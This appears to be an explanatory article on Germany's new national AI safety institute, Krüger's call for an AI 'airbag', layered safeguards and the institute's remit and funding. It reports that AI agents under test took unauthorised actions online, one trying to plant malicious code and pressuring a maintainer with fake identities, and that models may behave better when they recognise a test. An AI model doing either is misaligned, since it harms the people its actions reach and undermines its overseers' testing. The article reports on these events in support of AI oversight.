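An airbag inflates automatically in a crash, after the driver and the brakes have failed to prevent it. Taken literally, Krüger's claim is that AI lacks a last safeguard that works automatically and reliably when everything else has failed. He did not claim that AI has no safeguards.

The 2026 report similarly found that developers' technical precautions had become more sophisticated but were still vulnerable. Twice as many companies as a year earlier had written Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which are voluntary plans to limit the risks of their models. "Defence in depth", the practice of combining several imperfect measures so that one can catch what another misses, had also become more common. For example, a developer might train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with building a weapon, then add one filter to screen the user's message and another to screen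 the answer.

Suppose that each of these three layers misses one dangerous request in ten (an invented figure). If the misses are independent, only one request in 1,000 gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But an attacker can keep trying, and over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The misses may also not be independent. If a request in code words gets past the chatbot and both filters for the same reason, three layers are hardly better than one. Car designers have an easier problem, since crashes don't involve an attacker who looks for weak spots and keeps trying.

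An airbag also needs a trigger, which sensors provide by detecting that the car has suddenly slowed down. Many of the harms in the 2026 report have no such moment that could trigger a safety device. In one example from DFKI's summary, doctors who had used AI assistance became less attentive and less able to detect tumours.

The idea is more plausible for agents, because a program can watch for forbidden actions and cut the agent off. A case from July 2026 suggests that this would be useful. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes how agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing them. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was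 not actively monitoring it.

Even if someone built an airbag for AI, it would be hard to prove that it works. Carmakers can test an airbag by crashing a car on purpose and examining the dummy, but a model that recognises a test, as the October Key Update described, may behave better in the test than in use.

Krüger was right that a reliable last safeguard is missing. His airbag comparison is less helpful if it makes people wait for a single invention. A car's airbag supplements the seat belt, and AI safeguards are layered because no existing measure is good enough alone.

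### The institute that Germany set up

Germany's National Security Council, which brings together ministers and the heads of security agencies under Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided to create the institute on 8 June 2026. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the institute was meant to pool capacity for analysing modern AI models and their risks. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted it to test new models such as Mythos quickly and advise the government, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. The institute officially started work in Berlin on 31 August "ohne Fototermin und großen Bahnhof" (without a photo call or much ceremony), according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

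*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute as a "virtual institution" for now. It draws on two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which also enforces the EU's AI Act in Germany, covers safety more broadly. *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), published by the city's business-promotion site, Invest in Berlin, reports that the agencies are looking at the cyber capabilities of leading models and, increasingly, at loss of control. The government plans a second phase in which the institute will have more capacity and cover more topics, including the opportunities AI offers.

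Krüger got about half of what he had asked for.

| Krüger's request, February 2026 | What the institute provides |
|---|---|
| Somebody to watch AI and its risks | Analysis of leading models, starting with cyber risks |
| Continuous advice to the federal government | A central task, with an office close to the ministries |
| A reliable "airbag" | Research may help, but the institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model |
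| Investment in AI infrastructure and research | A separate decision, which founding the institute does not settle |

The government has not decided how broad the institute's remit will be. Bitkom wants it to study only threats to national security and sovereignty, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. It would leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics with other bodies. Wählisch reports that researchers at DFKI want to include privacy, ethics and human oversight, as well as the use of AI in workplaces, hospitals, public services and policing.

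An institute with a narrow remit can more easily hire specialists and build expertise. But in January 2025 Krüger named faulty AI systems in everyday life as the greatest danger, and an institute on Bitkom's model would leave much of that danger for others to address.

AI companies might also refuse to let the institute test unreleased models, since nothing obliges them to allow it. Pralle and colleagues think the link to BNetzA could deter them. A company that voluntarily reports a weakness may fear that BNetzA will use the information to ask the European Commission to take action under the AI Act. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute give the two agencies only general findings that do not identify a developer.

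That could protect access but make the institute less useful. Wählisch asks what happens when its researchers discover a serious threat, and who can then demand that the company fix it. If the finding has to stay confidential, the regulator may never learn of it. The government could reduce this conflict by agreeing with companies in advance on a short list of findings that the institute must pass on, such as a working attack on a power grid. Companies would then know what they risk by cooperating, though some might still refuse.

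The institute's pay rules and legal form are also undecided. Bodies funded by the federal government normally may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees earn, which makes it hard to compete with AI companies. Bitkom favours a state-owned limited company, as do Pralle and colleagues. SPRIND, Germany's state-owned company for high-risk innovation projects, can pay more where it has compelling reasons, but only because a special law allows it. The institute would need a similar law even if it were founded as a company. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term structure.

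### Did Krüger's call make a difference?

Krüger's call came four months before the decision, but it was not the first. In May 2024, Germany joined other governments at the Seoul summit in a statement supporting AI safety institutes. On 17 March 2025, two researchers at the Kira Center, a think tank, complained that nothing had happened since. Their paper, *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* ("Why Germany needs an AI Security Institute"; Fox and Leicht, 2025), proposed a small body to spot new developments early, advise the government on national security and research AI-supported threats. The first two tasks are much the same as those Krüger proposed.

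Fox and Leicht mainly argued that without an institute, Germany would depend on Britain or the United States to share their discoveries in time. Even if they did, someone in the German government would need to be able to understand the information. The EU's AI Office could not do this work because it has no mandate for national security. Fox and Leicht also mentioned a recent open letter in which German scientists called for an institute. They did not name the signatories, so Krüger could have been one.

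CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* goes further and presents a detailed concept for such an institute, by Krüger's DFKI colleagues Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski and four researchers from other institutions. Pralle and colleagues date a proposal by "a group of researchers" to October 2025, which is probably this one. If so, it predates Krüger's statement, and he may well have known of it, since he and Kersting had just written the infrastructure strategy together.

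Baum warned against building another centre in a fragmented field. He wanted a "roof" that connects science, industry, standards bodies and authorities such as BSI and BNetzA. The institute's first phase builds on those two agencies, but this is weak evidence that the government followed the concept, because they were obvious candidates anyway.

There is more evidence for the effect of Mythos. CERTAIN points out that Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the model's release, which made the lack of a German counterpart hard to ignore. A public debate followed about whether criminals or hostile states could use Mythos to attack Germany's financial system. According to CADE's *Germany plans AI safety institute to assess risks of advanced models*, the Security Council's decision came out of talks on what such models mean for cybersecurity. Krüger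 did not mention cyberattacks in his quoted comments in February, although DFKI's accompanying summary did.

The government would probably have founded the institute without Krüger's call. He may still have helped, since he leads a large research centre and could point to his seat on the panel. Any private conversations he had with ministries would leave no public record. A government paper citing him or a minister crediting him would be stronger evidence of his influence, but neither has turned up. No public comment by Krüger on the decision has turned up either.

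### DFKI's interest in the outcome

Krüger was asking for funding that DFKI could receive, as he had in January 2025. A government institute could also commission studies from DFKI or become a partner in its projects.

Krüger may be right despite his stake in the matter. Germany has few organisations with long experience in testing and certifying AI, so a government that ignored everyone with a stake would have hardly any experts to ask. His advice on which risks need watching is easier to check than his advice on how much to spend, because other researchers can examine the same evidence. Ministers would do well to seek advice on spending from people who do not receive the grants.

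A new institute could also hurt DFKI by competing with it for staff and money. Bitkom suggests giving the institute at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. The yearly €75 million is more than nine times what the government spent in 2024 on its programme for safe and ethically responsible AI. Bitkom wants the money released only as the institute hires top researchers, some of whom might come from DFKI. It also wants the institute's research to be clearly separated from that of existing centres.

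Official descriptions of the first phase give DFKI no role. In August 2026 the conservative opposition in Saarland's parliament called for the institute to come to Saarbrücken, where DFKI has one of its main sites, and the state's premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered help that could include temporarily paying the institute's rent. Several research institutions in Saarland supported the bid in a letter. Pralle and colleagues do not say whether DFKI was among them.

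Berlin won the first phase because it is close to the ministries, and DFKI also has a branch there. The government has not decided where the larger institute will go in the second phase, and Saarland intends to try again.
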